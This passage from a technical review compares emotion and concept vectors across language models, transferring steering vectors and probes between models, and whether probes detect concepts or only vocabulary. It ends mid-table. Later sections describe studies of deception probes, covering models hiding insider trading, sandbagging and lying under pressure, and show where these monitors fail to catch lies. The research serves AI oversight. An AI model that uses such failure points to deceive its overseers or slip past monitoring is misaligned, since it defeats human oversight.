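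The choice of emotions also affects the axes. When Hollowell recomputed them in Gemma 2 27B from random sets of 27 emotions, arousal moved off the second axis about two-thirds of the time. Its correlation with the second axis also changed sign several times before layer 27. Hollowell therefore doesn't count arousal as replicated, even though the headline figure of 0.67 matches Claude's almost exactly.

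In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, the result depended on which model wrote the stories. Neither model tested exceeded 0.21 with stories by Apertus-8B, but both exceeded 0.40 with stories by Gemma-4-E4B. Because Gemma's stories improved the result for both models, the difference probably comes from the texts rather than from a match between the model that wrote them and the model that read them. The paper suggests that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and bodily cues, but this hasn't been checked.

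Arousal is often not the second-largest source of variation, but models can still represent it. In Gemma 2 27B, a combination of several axes fitted to human ratings correlated with arousal at 0.89, though using several axes makes a chance match more likely. Someone who needs an arousal monitor should compute a vector from intense and calm texts instead of relying on the second axis.

### The choice of layer

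Sofroniew and colleagues read Claude's activations at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Researchers who chose a layer by testing ended up at widely varying depths.

| Model | Test used to choose the layer | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Lowest average cosine between emotions | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Lowest average cosine between emotions | 38% |
| Mistral 7B | Lowest average cosine between emotions | 41% |
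| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Lowest average cosine between emotions | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Detection of 1,036 concepts in new stories | 44% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Detection of 1,036 concepts in new stories | 52% |
| Qwen3-8B | Detection of 1,036 concepts in new stories | 61% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Strongest valence axis | 31–38% |
| Apertus-8B | Strongest valence axis | 72–97% |

The first test, Jeong's, has a mathematical weakness. Subtracting the overall average makes the 21 vectors add up to zero. If they also have the same length, their average cosine is exactly −1/20, the lowest value possible for any 21 vectors, regardless of how they are arranged. The test therefore favours layers where the vectors have similar lengths, and it is a poor measure of how well a layer separates the emotions. Detecting emotions in new stories is closer to what a monitor must do.

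The same test gave opposite patterns across layers in Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. In Apertus-8B, the first axis had almost no correlation with valence in the first half of the network, then exceeded 0.60 by layer 21 of 32. In Gemma-4-E4B, the correlation peaked early. With the stories written by Apertus, it fell almost to zero by layer 18 of 42 and recovered only to about 0.2 in the last layers. Someone who tested Gemma-4-E4B only at two-thirds depth might have concluded that the recipe had failed.

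Gemma-4-E4B may still have represented valence at layer 18, however. The overall arrangement of the emotions stayed similar throughout the network, so valence probably moved to an axis that explains less of the variation when something else became the largest source. A vector computed from pleasant and unpleasant texts might still detect valence at that layer, but the study didn't test one.

In a single model, many neighbouring layers can be equally good. In Gemma 2 27B, the table of cosines at layer 31 was practically identical to those at layers 27 to 34 (similarity 0.999). Similarity was lower in the first 22 layers (about 0.89) and the last five (0.95). Hollowell recomputed the vectors and found the same drop in the last layers, but the instruction-tuned version changed much less there. A safe procedure for a new model is to try every layer on labelled texts and choose one from the middle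 of a stable range, away from the final layers.

### Promoted words

In Claude, emotion vectors promoted tokens that suited the emotion. This check is less reliable in Gemma 2. Hollowell had a language model judge the top five tokens for each of twelve emotions in each of the six versions. An emotion passed if at least two of the five tokens related to it, and between seven and eleven emotions passed in each version. "Happy", "proud", "desperate" and "surprised" passed in all six versions, "guilty" in two and "calm" in one.

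In the base 9B model, none of the five tokens that the "guilty" vector promoted most had anything to do with guilt. In the base 27B model, "guilt" came first, followed by unrelated fragments. Yet the emotion vectors are arranged almost identically in these models, so a vector can have the expected relations with other vectors and still promote odd words.

This check also starts to work at different depths in different models. Hollowell ranked each emotion's own word among all 256,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The typical emotion word was in the top 10,000 from the first layer in the 2B and 9B models, but only from layer 23, halfway through, in both 27B models. The difference may come from training rather than size, because Google trained the two smaller models to imitate a larger one and the 27B model from scratch.

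### The user's emotion and the assistant's

The correlation between emotion readings at the end of the user's message and those just before the reply was only 0.11 in Claude, but 0.63 in Llama 3.3 70B. A high "afraid" reading before the reply could therefore mean different things in the two models. In Claude it would suggest that the coming reply expresses fear or concern, whereas in Llama it might mostly reflect fear in the user's message. An operator who wants to monitor the assistant would have to repeat this test on each model.

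### What agreement between models proves

Similar results across models are good evidence that the method is repeatable, but weaker evidence that the vectors measure emotions, because results can match for other reasons.

One reason the tables agree is that every model's vectors come from the same stories. Any stock gesture in the stories about fear becomes part of every model's fear vector, which increases the agreement. The experiment with Apertus and Gemma stories is the best check on this so far. When a different model wrote the stories, the peak valence correlations stayed between 0.72 and 0.83, but the highest arousal correlation in Apertus-8B more than doubled.

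Word meaning alone also produces much of the arrangement. Before its first layer, a language model looks up a fixed list of numbers for each token. Hollowell averaged these lists over the stories and computed emotion vectors from them without running the network. In all six Gemma 2 models, the first axis of these vectors already correlated with valence at 0.48 to 0.51. In the base 27B model, their table of cosines had a similarity of 0.88 to the table at layer 31, about the same as the tables from the first twelve layers. This baseline makes the agreement of 0.99 between models less impressive.

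Arousal had a correlation of only 0.13 to 0.18 at this stage, so the network's layers must build most of it. They also raise the correlation for valence to between 0.71 and 0.78. Something beyond individual words therefore contributes, but comparing finished models can't show how much of their agreement comes from it.

Jeong lists three possible explanations for the shared arrangement but can't choose between them: learning to predict text may always lead to it, the models may have inherited it from overlapping training data, or it may reflect how English describes emotion. Testing models trained on separate collections of text, or mainly on other languages, could help tell these explanations apart.

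A shared arrangement is also a poor guide to how a model behaves. Jeong compared Qwen 2.5 1.5B with Llama 3.2 3B, whose emotion tables had a correlation of 0.81. When a user kept insisting on a wrong answer, Qwen abandoned its correct one in eight of ten scenarios, while Llama did so in two. This comparison covers only one pair of models and one kind of behaviour, but it suggests that similar tables of vectors don't necessarily imply similar risks.

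The comparison is still useful as a fault check. Someone who computes 171 emotion vectors for a new model can compare the cosines between them with the cosines between Hollowell's published vectors for Gemma 2. A low correlation would suggest a bug, a bad layer or too few stories, while a high one would mean the vectors are ready for a proper test on labelled texts.

### Other kinds of language model

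These comparisons of open models cover only transformers that write one token at a time, and Jeong identifies the lack of other designs as a gap. The recipe has had some success in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a mixture-of-experts transformer, in which only a few of many parallel subnetworks process each token. Zeng and colleagues steered 18 traits in it, but they didn't compare the arrangement of its vectors with that in other models.

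None of these studies covers state-space models, which compress earlier text into a running summary, or diffusion language models, which refine many tokens together over several passes. A state-space model still has an activation for each token at each layer, so researchers could apply the recipe with few changes. In a diffusion model, a token has a different activation on every pass, so they would have to choose a pass as well as a layer.

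## Can a vector from one model be used in another?

A vector from one model can often be used in another if researchers first learn a map between the two models' activation spaces. A probe trained on one version of a model can work on another version without a map. However, a transferred vector usually works less well in the second model, and for a single concept, transfer rarely takes less work than using the original method to find a new vector there.

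### Why copying the numbers fails

Two models can arrange their concepts in the same way but store them along different axes, so a vector copied from one may not represent the same concept in the other. If their activations also have different numbers of entries, the copied vector is the wrong length.

In *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried copying vectors between the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, whose activations have the same number of entries. One of their concepts was corrigibility, the willingness to let people change one's goals. They asked each model 50 questions with two possible answers and measured the probability it gave to the corrigible answer.

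| Vector added | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 82% |
| The model's own | 91% | 90% |
| The other model's, copied | 56% | 48% |
| The other model's, through a learned map | 91% | 91% |

Both models did worse with the copied vectors than with no vector. Their scores fell towards 50%, the level expected from guessing, as they also did with vectors multiplied by a random matrix. A copied vector therefore seems to disrupt the model without conveying the concept.

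### Learning a map

To learn a map, researchers run the same texts through both models and pair up the activations. If s is the source model's activation on a text and t is the target model's, the usual map is

t ≈ Ws + b

where W is a matrix and b is a fixed offset. Least squares chooses the W and b that make the total squared error over n texts as small as possible:

‖t₁ − Ws₁ − b‖² + … + ‖tₙ − Wsₙ − b‖²

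Orthogonal Procrustes minimises the same kind of error but only lets W rotate or reflect the space. Such a map preserves all lengths and angles, so it can't correct for a model that stretches some directions more than others, but it is less likely to overfit. Overfitting is a risk because these maps are large. A map from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B has 2,304 × 3,584 weights, or about 8.3 million. With fewer than 2,304 texts, infinitely many least-squares maps fit the data perfectly but give different results on new texts.

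If the two models split text into different tokens, their activations can't be matched token by token. Researchers then use one activation per text from each model, such as the one at the last token.

The offset b cancels when one activation is subtracted from another, so a difference in means needs only W:

(Ws₊ + b) − (Ws₋ + b) = W(s₊ − s₋)

### Steering vectors and probes move in opposite directions

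Adding a direction d to the source activation changes the mapped activation by Wd:

W(s + d) = Ws + Wd

A steering vector therefore moves forwards, from the source to the target. Now take a probe u that someone fitted in the target. Leaving out the offset, which shifts every reading equally, its reading is

u · t ≈ u · (Ws) = (Wᵀu) · s

where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. The vector Wᵀu gives the same reading from the source's activations, so the same map carries the probe backwards, from the target to the source.

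Suppose activations have two numbers, and the target stores the first one doubled. The target's probe is (1, 1).

| Text | Source | Target | Target read with (1, 1) | Source read with (2, 1) | Source read with (½, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 3) | (2, 3) | 5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| B | (3, 1) | (6, 1) | 7 | 7 | 2.5 |

Here Wᵀu is (2, 1), which reproduces the target's readings exactly. But if (1, 1) were a steering vector, its counterpart in the source would be (½, 1), because the map doubles the first number. Using (½, 1) as a probe would rank the texts in the wrong order. If the map were a pure rotation, the two counterparts would be the same, so either method would give the correct probe.

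In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) derive the same rule for sparse autoencoders. They learn a map from each model to the other, then send the autoencoder's reading directions through one map and its writing directions through the other.

A difference-in-means vector v can be used for both steering and monitoring, so an operator has to choose how to transfer it. Wv approximates the vector that the same method would have produced in the target model. It is suitable for steering and can also work as a monitor, but its readings will be on a different scale from the source's. To preserve the source's readings, the operator has to map the target's activations into the source model's space and project them onto v. The operator should always use this second method for a trained probe.

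### How well do transferred vectors steer?

The success of the mapped vectors in the first table is partly built in. Huang and colleagues fitted each map on the same texts that defined the concept. If there are fewer texts than dimensions, least squares can usually reproduce the target's activations on those texts exactly. The mapped difference in means is then simply the target's own:

W(μ₊ − μ₋) = Wμ₊ − Wμ₋ = the target's difference in means

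Huang and colleagues also ran a fairer test, in which they fitted the map on texts about a different concept. The next table shows their average results for two emotions in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B. A judge model scored the replies from 0 to 10 for how well they matched the emotion.

| Vector added | Happiness | Fear |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| The model's own | 8.1 | 7.6 |
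| Transferred, map fitted on the same concept | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Transferred, map fitted on another concept | 6.3 | 5.0 |

With the fairer map, the transferred vectors kept about 40% of the effect for happiness and 15% for fear. Some behaviours transferred better. For example, the corrigibility vector from Llama 2 still raised corrigibility in Llama 3.1 to 91%. A map fitted on a narrow set of texts captures only the directions in which those texts differ, so it may transfer other concepts badly.

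Fitting the map on more varied text should help. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) fitted a map from Gemma 2 2B to 9B on ten million tokens of general text. On most of their multiple-choice tasks, the larger model's answers when steered with a transferred vector correlated highly with its answers when steered with its own vector. Their formula adds the offset b to the steering vector, which shifts every transferred vector in the same direction and may have weakened the results. They also note that Oozeer and colleagues, in concurrent work, got mixed or negative results with maps of this form and relied mainly on a nonlinear map.

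Researchers can even fit a map without running any text through the models. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, used the matrix that turns a model's final activation into scores for the next token. This matrix has a list of numbers for each token, and models with the same tokenizer have the same tokens, so the researchers could pair the lists across models. They did this for 100,000 tokens and fitted W by least squares. Vectors for seven behaviours from Llama 3 1B and 3B, once mapped with W, steered the 8B model, in most cases with effects similar to those of its own vectors. This works because each layer adds to the residual stream, so a direction that promotes certain words at the end can often do so when added earlier. The method requires a shared tokenizer, and the researchers tested it only within the Llama 3 and GPT-2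 families.

Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest comparison across model families in *Atlas-Alignment*. Their source was a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B with about 16,000 labelled components, and their main target was the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. They computed vectors for ten concepts, such as gardening and video games, in both models and used a Procrustes map to transfer the Gemma vectors to Llama. A steering score of 0 means the concept appears no more often than without steering, and 100 means it appears in every output.

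| Layer of Llama 3.1 8B | Its own vectors | Transferred vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 20 |
| 12 | 49 | 38 |
| 19 | 51 | 37 |
| 25 | 34 | 28 |
| 30 | 38 | 38 |

The transferred vectors were 5.6 points behind on average. The gap was larger at layers 12 and 19, where steering worked best and an operator would be most likely to use it. The transferred vectors lost 21% and 28% of the effect at those layers, respectively.

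The choice of map made a bigger difference. Least squares averaged 4.6 points, barely above the 2.5 for random directions. In another test, its results got worse as the training data grew from 10,000 to 500,000 sentences, while Procrustes kept improving. This is possibly because many autoencoder components are rarely active, and least squares can give them extreme weights that a rotation cannot. Least squares worked well between ordinary activations in other studies, so the result may be specific to autoencoders.

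### How well do transferred probes detect?

Fewer studies have tested detection, which matters more for a monitor. Chen and colleagues mapped activations from Pythia 160M into the activation space of Pythia 70M, then applied probes trained on the smaller model. Averaged over eight classification datasets, these probes were about as accurate as probes trained directly on the larger model. This result is encouraging, but both models are tiny and were trained on the same data.

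Puri and colleagues tested transfer between model families by checking whether a mapped direction ranks sentences as the original autoencoder component does. With Procrustes, the AUROC was 0.81 to 0.86 across six models. For one layer of Llama, the AUROC rose from 0.71 with 1,000 training sentences to 0.84 with 50,000, but only to 0.86 with 500,000.

Each of these maps links one source layer to one target layer. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) instead predict each target layer's activations from a weighted mixture of all the source layers. A small attention network sets the weights for each prompt, and another network converts the mixture into the target's space. They trained maps for 42 ordered pairs of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using only about 1,000 conversations. Limiting each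 target layer to a single source layer made the maps worse, which suggests that a computation in one layer of one model may be spread over several layers of another.

To test probes, they mapped one model's activations into a second model and applied the second model's hallucination probe to trivia questions. The table gives the AUROC for their method and two alternatives.

| Map | Similar size | Larger to smaller | Smaller to larger |
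|---|---|---|---|
| Many-to-many | 0.683 | 0.658 | 0.693 |
| Layers paired by relative depth | 0.646 | 0.654 | 0.664 |
| Separate linear map for each pair of layers | 0.589 | 0.605 | 0.601 |

The many-to-many map performed best of these and also transferred steering vectors better than the alternatives. But an AUROC below 0.7 is too low for a dependable alarm. Weak original probes may partly explain the low score, since hallucination is hard to detect even within one model.

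There is also a conceptual problem with using these maps to monitor a model's own behavior, because they are trained to predict what the other model's activations would be on the same text. For a property of the text, such as urgency, the two models should agree. But two models get different questions wrong, so a good map could end up indicating that the other model would have made a mistake. The same problem applies to monitors for deception, where the operator wants to know whether this particular model is lying.

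### Do vectors survive fine-tuning?

Versions of the same model start from the same weights, so their axes largely match, and a probe trained on an earlier version may work unchanged on a later one. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. Tsatsos then applied each probe to the developer's instruction-tuned version of the base model and to a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by training the same base model on 800,000 outputs from its R1 system.

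The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on new types of prompt from the same test suite, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on an independent set of 2,474 prompts. The rotation had little effect partly because much of it was into directions along which the prompts barely varied. Other concepts' directions had rotated by similar amounts in the reasoning models. The size of the rotation didn't predict the change in accuracy, so an operator can't tell from the angle alone whether a probe still works.

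AUROC also doesn't measure whether the old threshold still works on the new version. Tsatsos gave all the models raw prompts without chat formatting, whereas a deployed assistant receives formatted conversations. In practice, it makes sense to keep the old probe but recalibrate its threshold on the new version.

Steering vectors seem to lose more when moved between models. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) swapped vectors trained to improve mathematical reasoning between versions of the same model, without a map. The base model gained 28% to 74% as much from a vector taken from its instruction-tuned or mathematics version as from its own. These vectors came from training rather than a difference in means, so the loss may be different for ordinary concept vectors.

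Even for reading, transfer from a base model to its chat version can fail. Tsatsos cites earlier work in which a sparse autoencoder trained on base Mistral 7B worked almost perfectly in the chat version, but one trained on the first Gemma 2B base model reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly. Sharing a base model still appears to matter. In another study Tsatsos cites, directions that detected deliberately planted misbehaviour worked across models fine-tuned from the same base, but not across models with different bases.

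### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a hypothesis that could explain why a map between separately trained models would exist. They suggested that as neural networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of the world, even if some learn from text and others from images. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's story of prisoners who know real objects only by their shadows on a cave wall. In this analogy, the shadows correspond to the training data.

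Bello and colleagues show how a shared representation would produce a linear map. Suppose z lists the features of a text, and each model stores its own linear version of that list:

s = Pz and t = Qz

If s preserves all the information in z, some matrix P⁺ recovers z from s. Then t = QP⁺s, so the map W is QP⁺. If the source model is too small to represent some feature, no map can recover that feature from s.

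Model stitching shows that loss. Researchers run a text through the first part of one model, convert the activation with a linear map, and let a second model finish the computation. When Chen and colleagues stitched Gemma 2 2B into 9B, the error in predicting the next token was 3.28, compared with 2.36 for the 9B model alone and 2.52 for the 2B model alone. Stitching 9B into 2B gave an error of 2.73. The larger model's later layers apparently need information that a linear map can't extract from the smaller model's activations.

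The main evidence for the hypothesis is that more capable language models match vision models more closely in which items they represent as most similar. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that this trend continues in newer models if the image captions are clean and informative. But language and vision models still match each other far less closely than models of the same kind do.

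The evidence is weaker for measures that compare whole spaces. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (Gröger et al., 2026) corrected the scores for the similarity expected by chance. The upward trend with model size then largely disappeared for these global measures but remained for measures that compare nearest neighbours. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that the correction itself can remove the trend when researchers take the best score over many layers, so it is still unclear whether whole spaces converge.

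This dispute matters for transfer because two sets of vectors can have the same neighbours without being related by a linear map. For example, points on a straight line can have the same neighbours as points on an arc, but no linear map turns the line into the arc.

Similarity between models can also have more ordinary causes. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained networks with random weights scored 0.864 on a common similarity measure, while trained networks scored 0.612. Shared architecture alone can therefore produce a high score, although it can't explain why a transferred happiness vector makes a model write more happily. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found robust clusters of related words in three of four models, but robust clusters of disguised synonyms in only one. This pattern is better explained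 by models learning which words occur together than by a deep common understanding. An operator can test a map between two particular models directly on new texts without settling why the models are similar.

### When is transfer worth it?

Transferring a vector and rerunning the recipe both require access to the target's activations, but they differ in how much text the models have to process. Scherbakov and colleagues got stable vectors from 128 stories per side, or roughly 100,000 tokens per concept. Bello and colleagues ran ten million tokens through two models to fit one map. That much computation would be enough to rerun the recipe for about 200 concepts, with no loss from transfer. Fitting a map on 50,000 short sentences, which was nearly enough for Puri and colleagues, would take as much computation as rerunning the recipe for about 30 concepts. Writing new stories takes little extra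 work, and existing ones can be reused.

A transferred vector also needs testing in the target model, which requires labelled texts. Anyone with a few hundred of these can compute a vector directly in the target model instead, so transfer makes most sense when there are too few texts to do that. For example, a hospital or company might be willing to share a vector but not the private records used to compute it. The recipient could then fit a map between the two models on public text and use a small labelled set only to check the result and choose a threshold.

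A shortage of labels is a good reason to transfer a vector only in some cases. Labels that describe a text, such as whether it is sarcastic, remain valid for every model, so they can be reused to build a new vector for each one. But if the labels describe a model's own conduct, such as whether it lied in a transcript, they have to be collected again for each model. Transfer would save the most work for these concepts, but the transferred vector may track the conduct of the original model instead of the new one.

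Transfer can also help when a model refuses to produce the examples that the recipe needs, as gpt-oss-20b did for "evil". It can also avoid the need to rebuild a large library of labelled autoencoder components, which takes a lot of resources. Puri and colleagues estimate that aligning a new model with an existing library takes between a hundredth and a tenth of the resources needed to interpret it from scratch.

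When a monitored model has a new version, the operator can use the old probe to monitor it from the first day, while building a new probe by the same method and comparing the two on the same labelled texts.

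## Does the vector detect the concept or only its vocabulary and topic?

In a test of ten concepts, most vectors did not depend on a short list of telltale words. But a vector can still respond to something else that appeared with the concept in the example texts, such as a style of prompt. This has been a serious problem for deception probes, some of which separate honest from deceptive texts almost perfectly in one setting and do worse than chance in another.

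### What else a vector might detect

If an assistant sees a test fail and then writes "All four tests passed", a monitor for lying should flag the sentence, even though nothing in its wording suggests deception. None of the sentences in the next table is a lie, but each could trigger a monitor whose vector represents something other than lying.

| What the vector detects | Sentence that could cause a false alarm |
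|---|---|
| Words that often appear in texts about deception | "The golf ball had a bad lie, and her trick shot missed." |
| A topic or style that often goes with deception | "A company spokesman confirmed that the factory reopened on Monday." |
| Talk about deception | "Iago makes Othello believe that his wife is unfaithful." |

The sentence about Othello does concern deception, so a vector that responds to it has captured the right concept, even though the model is only describing deception and not engaging in it. Such a vector would be useful for finding stories about betrayal, but not for monitoring an assistant. A test set can't reveal any of these mistakes if all its lies share the same vocabulary, topic and setting.

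### Characteristic words

Scherbakov and colleagues measured how well the words alone distinguish the two stories in each of their pairs. The two stories share a setup but often differ in wording. For example, "sorry" appears in 39 of the 200 English stories about admitting an error and in none of the 200 about hiding one.

The researchers computed a difference in means from word counts instead of activations. They represented each story by how often it used each word and two-word phrase, with less weight on common ones, and tested the result on held-out stories. The median AUROC over the 1,036 pairs was 0.986, and 92% of pairs scored above 0.90. Removing 107 common function words, such as "the" and "to", lowered the median only to 0.984.

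Activation vectors built from 128 stories per side had AUROCs of 0.985 to 0.997 on new stories, hardly better than word counts, so a high score on such stories can't show that a vector detects anything beyond vocabulary. Word counts are less effective at separating truthfulness from lying, with an AUROC of 0.834, because honest and dishonest characters use many of the same words.

To test the vectors more directly, the researchers chose ten pairs and found the 30 words most distinctive of each side. They masked all 60 by replacing them with neutral nouns such as "thing" and "place", then recomputed the vectors in Qwen3-8B. As a control, they masked 60 other words in the same way. The table shows six of the ten pairs, each named after one side. The last column gives the AUROC from word counts that exclude function words, before masking.

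| Concept | Cosine with original vector, distinctive words masked | Cosine with original vector, other words masked | AUROC from words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Excessive validation | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Self-preservation | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| Legalism | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Universalism | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Utilitarian push | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

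Eight of the ten vectors kept a cosine of 0.94 to 0.98 with the original. The result for self-preservation means little, since words barely separated its stories. The result for legalism is more informative, because words separated its stories perfectly, yet the vector hardly moved.

A high cosine could in principle hide a large change in the part of the vector that is specific to the concept. About two-thirds of a typical vector's squared length lies along six broad directions, such as good against bad. If masking left that part alone and changed only the direction of the rest, the overall cosine would be

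2/3 + c/3

where c is the cosine between the old and new versions of the specific part. An overall cosine of 0.96 then gives c = 0.88, so most of the specific part would survive. For "utilitarian push", 0.78 gives c = 0.34, so most of it would be lost. Masking may also have removed some of the concept itself there, if the stories depend on words for a particular action.

The test shows that most of these vectors don't depend on just a few keywords, but they may still depend on wording, because the stories may contain hundreds of weaker cues. The researchers did not report how well word counts separated the stories after masking, so it is unclear how much lexical information was left. The test also covered only ten pairs in one model, with English stories only, which is too little evidence to say how often a vector behaves like the one for "utilitarian push".

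The researchers scored each word by how strongly it is associated with one side of a pair, then correlated these scores with the readings at single tokens in Qwen3-8B. The correlation between a token's reading and its own word's score was 0.36 near the first layer and fell to 0.075 at the output. At layer 22, the reading's correlation with the scores of the preceding words was 0.44. A reading in the middle layers therefore depends on the preceding text, but a running tally of suggestive words would produce the same pattern.

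In real text, the strongest readings often fall near words related to the concept. For example, the vector for admitting an error responds to apologies. A monitor using it might miss someone who corrects a mistake without saying sorry.

### Matched sentences and control tasks

Another approach is to keep such cues out of the examples from the start. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) did this for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy in *What are They Thinking?*. They used 30,000 short passages from old books as templates. For each template, GPT-4o wrote one sentence with the concept and one without it, both imitating its structure. In one pair, Jake confidently announces that he aims to reach a million followers, while Sarah posts with certainty that she needs the followers to see something.

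The researchers used a second prompt to have GPT-4o label every sentence, and kept only the pairs with opposite labels. They had refined this prompt until GPT-4o's labels matched human labels on more than 90% of at least 360 examples. The final datasets contain between 8,296 and 15,350 examples per concept. The researchers trained linear probes on them at every layer of seven models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The ambition probe for Llama-3-8B, applied to the last token of a sentence, was 91% accurate at layer 15 and 92% at the last layer.

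They then ran control tasks, which address a criticism of probing that Hewitt and Liang made in 2019. A probe learns from labelled examples, so it may learn to perform a task that the model doesn't perform. High accuracy would then reflect what the probe learned more than what the model does. In a control task, researchers remove the information the probe is supposed to find, or limit how much the probe can learn, and measure how its accuracy changes.

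In one control, Abdelwahab and colleagues trained the probes with random labels or on random text and tested them on the real examples. Accuracy fell to about 50% in every model. This control can't distinguish a probe that detects ambition from one that counts words, because random labels contain no information about ambition and no method could learn to detect it from them. When Scherbakov and colleagues shuffled the labels, the AUROC of their word counts also fell to about 0.5.

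As the other control, the researchers made the probes smaller by compressing each activation with principal component analysis, so that a probe had only 20, 40 or 80 weights instead of 4,096. With 40 weights, the ambition probe for Llama-3-8B was still 78% accurate at layer 15 and 84% at the last layer. A probe this small has little capacity to memorise examples, so the model's activations must supply most of the relevant information, though that information could still be about words rather than the concept.

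One result suggests that much of what the vector detects is vocabulary. A probe identified ambition with 87% accuracy using only the average of the tokens' embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that represent tokens before the first layer. The templates match the two sentences in structure but not in vocabulary, and the sentences about ambitious people use words like "aim" and "excel".

The researchers also tracked each concept through 50 stories. Each story has three paragraphs and 32 sentences, and the concept appears only in the two sentences that link the paragraphs. On average, the probe's output at each word rose above 0.5 in those two sentences and fell below it afterwards. When the probe instead read the average of all activations up to that point, the pattern disappeared.

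Abdelwahab and colleagues conclude that the model registers more than a bag of words. The stories show that a probe can locate a concept in a longer text, which is useful for monitoring. But an average over hundreds of words would dilute any brief signal, and counting words sentence by sentence might locate the same two sentences. A stricter test would use texts whose vocabulary conflicts with the concept they express.

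### Style, setting and related concepts

Even with perfectly matched words, a probe could rely on other cues. In the experiments in *Rift* (2026) with a small Qwen model, every prompt that asked for a lie began by proposing a fiction game, while every honest prompt was a short, direct question. The researchers trained a probe on one subject, such as geography, and tested it on others, such as science. Success on a new subject would not prove that the probe detects lies, because the lying prompts in every subject include the fiction game. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template and suggests training and testing on different forms of deception.

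A related concept can have the same effect as a shared template. In Qwen3-8B, Scherbakov and colleagues' vector for warmth against coldness has a cosine similarity of 0.943 with their vector for empathy against indifference. The two directions differ by more than sampling noise can explain, but most texts that score high on one will also score high on the other. The researchers therefore advise treating a high score as evidence for a concept, not as proof that it alone is active.

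### Deception probes on new data

Deception probes are the most thoroughly tested case of the difference between talking about a concept and engaging in it. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe to detect which of two instructions a model had received. One told the model to pretend to be an honest person, and the other told it to pretend to be a deceptive one. The same factual statement, for example about blue whales, followed both instructions. The training data excluded the last five tokens of each statement, so the probe couldn't simply learn to detect whether the statement was true.

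The researchers supplied the statements in these examples, so the model isn't lying. The probe learns how prompting for deception changes the activations. Even so, its AUROC was above 0.96 on more realistic tests, including one in which the model hides insider trading and one in which it deliberately underperforms on an evaluation (sandbagging).

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested the same kind of probe in Gemma 2 9B on ten datasets. They also wrote other prompt pairs, many targeting a particular kind of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure. The table gives the AUROC for the original prompt pair and for the best targeted pair on each dataset. The MASK benchmark pressures models to lie.

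| Dataset | Original prompt pair | Best targeted pair |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing game (told to lie) | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK, doubling down | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten | 0.689 | 0.797 |

An AUROC of 0.374 means that the probe usually gave honest answers a higher deception score than lies. Yet when the researchers trained a new probe on 80% of each dataset and tested it on the rest, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. So the activations contain enough information to separate lies from honest answers in those nine datasets, but a probe trained on other data often detects something else. The near-perfect scores may also depend on cues specific to each dataset.

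In one case, the original probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive. The model was playing a Boeing spokesperson whose instructions allowed it to leave out damaging information, and it was asked whether the company had known about software problems before two crashes. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may flag honest answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. The probe also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

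Across 2,000 deception probes, the wording of the prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of factual statements explained only 2.5%. The researchers conclude that the probes detect deceptive intent, and they recommend deciding which kind of deception matters and building a probe for it. The result also fits a simpler explanation, that a probe learns whatever its two prompts contrast.

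The gains from targeting are also uncertain. The figures in the last column come from choosing the best probe after seeing the results, and a single probe chosen beforehand averaged only 0.721. On artificial examples of 16 known kinds of deception, the matching probe beat the original in 12 cases, so targeting seems to help when the operator knows what to look for.

### Role-play and obedience

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) looked for the cues that probes rely on. They collected 8,916 answers from three models. Each model answered factual questions once as a normal assistant and once as a character who rejects the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The researchers counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as a normal assistant, even if it fit the character.

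In the simplest test, the system prompt alone is enough to distinguish true answers from false ones, because a character gives every false answer and the assistant gives every true one. The researchers therefore also placed the true answers after the character's system prompt, so that both kinds of answer had the same context.

Another test used answers that were either correct or in the requested format, but not both. The model had to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The correct answer appeared in round brackets, "(13)", and a wrong one in square brackets, "[11]". The table shows the AUROC in Llama 3.3 70B for five of the earlier probes and a new one.

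| What the probe learned from | Different system prompts | Same system prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
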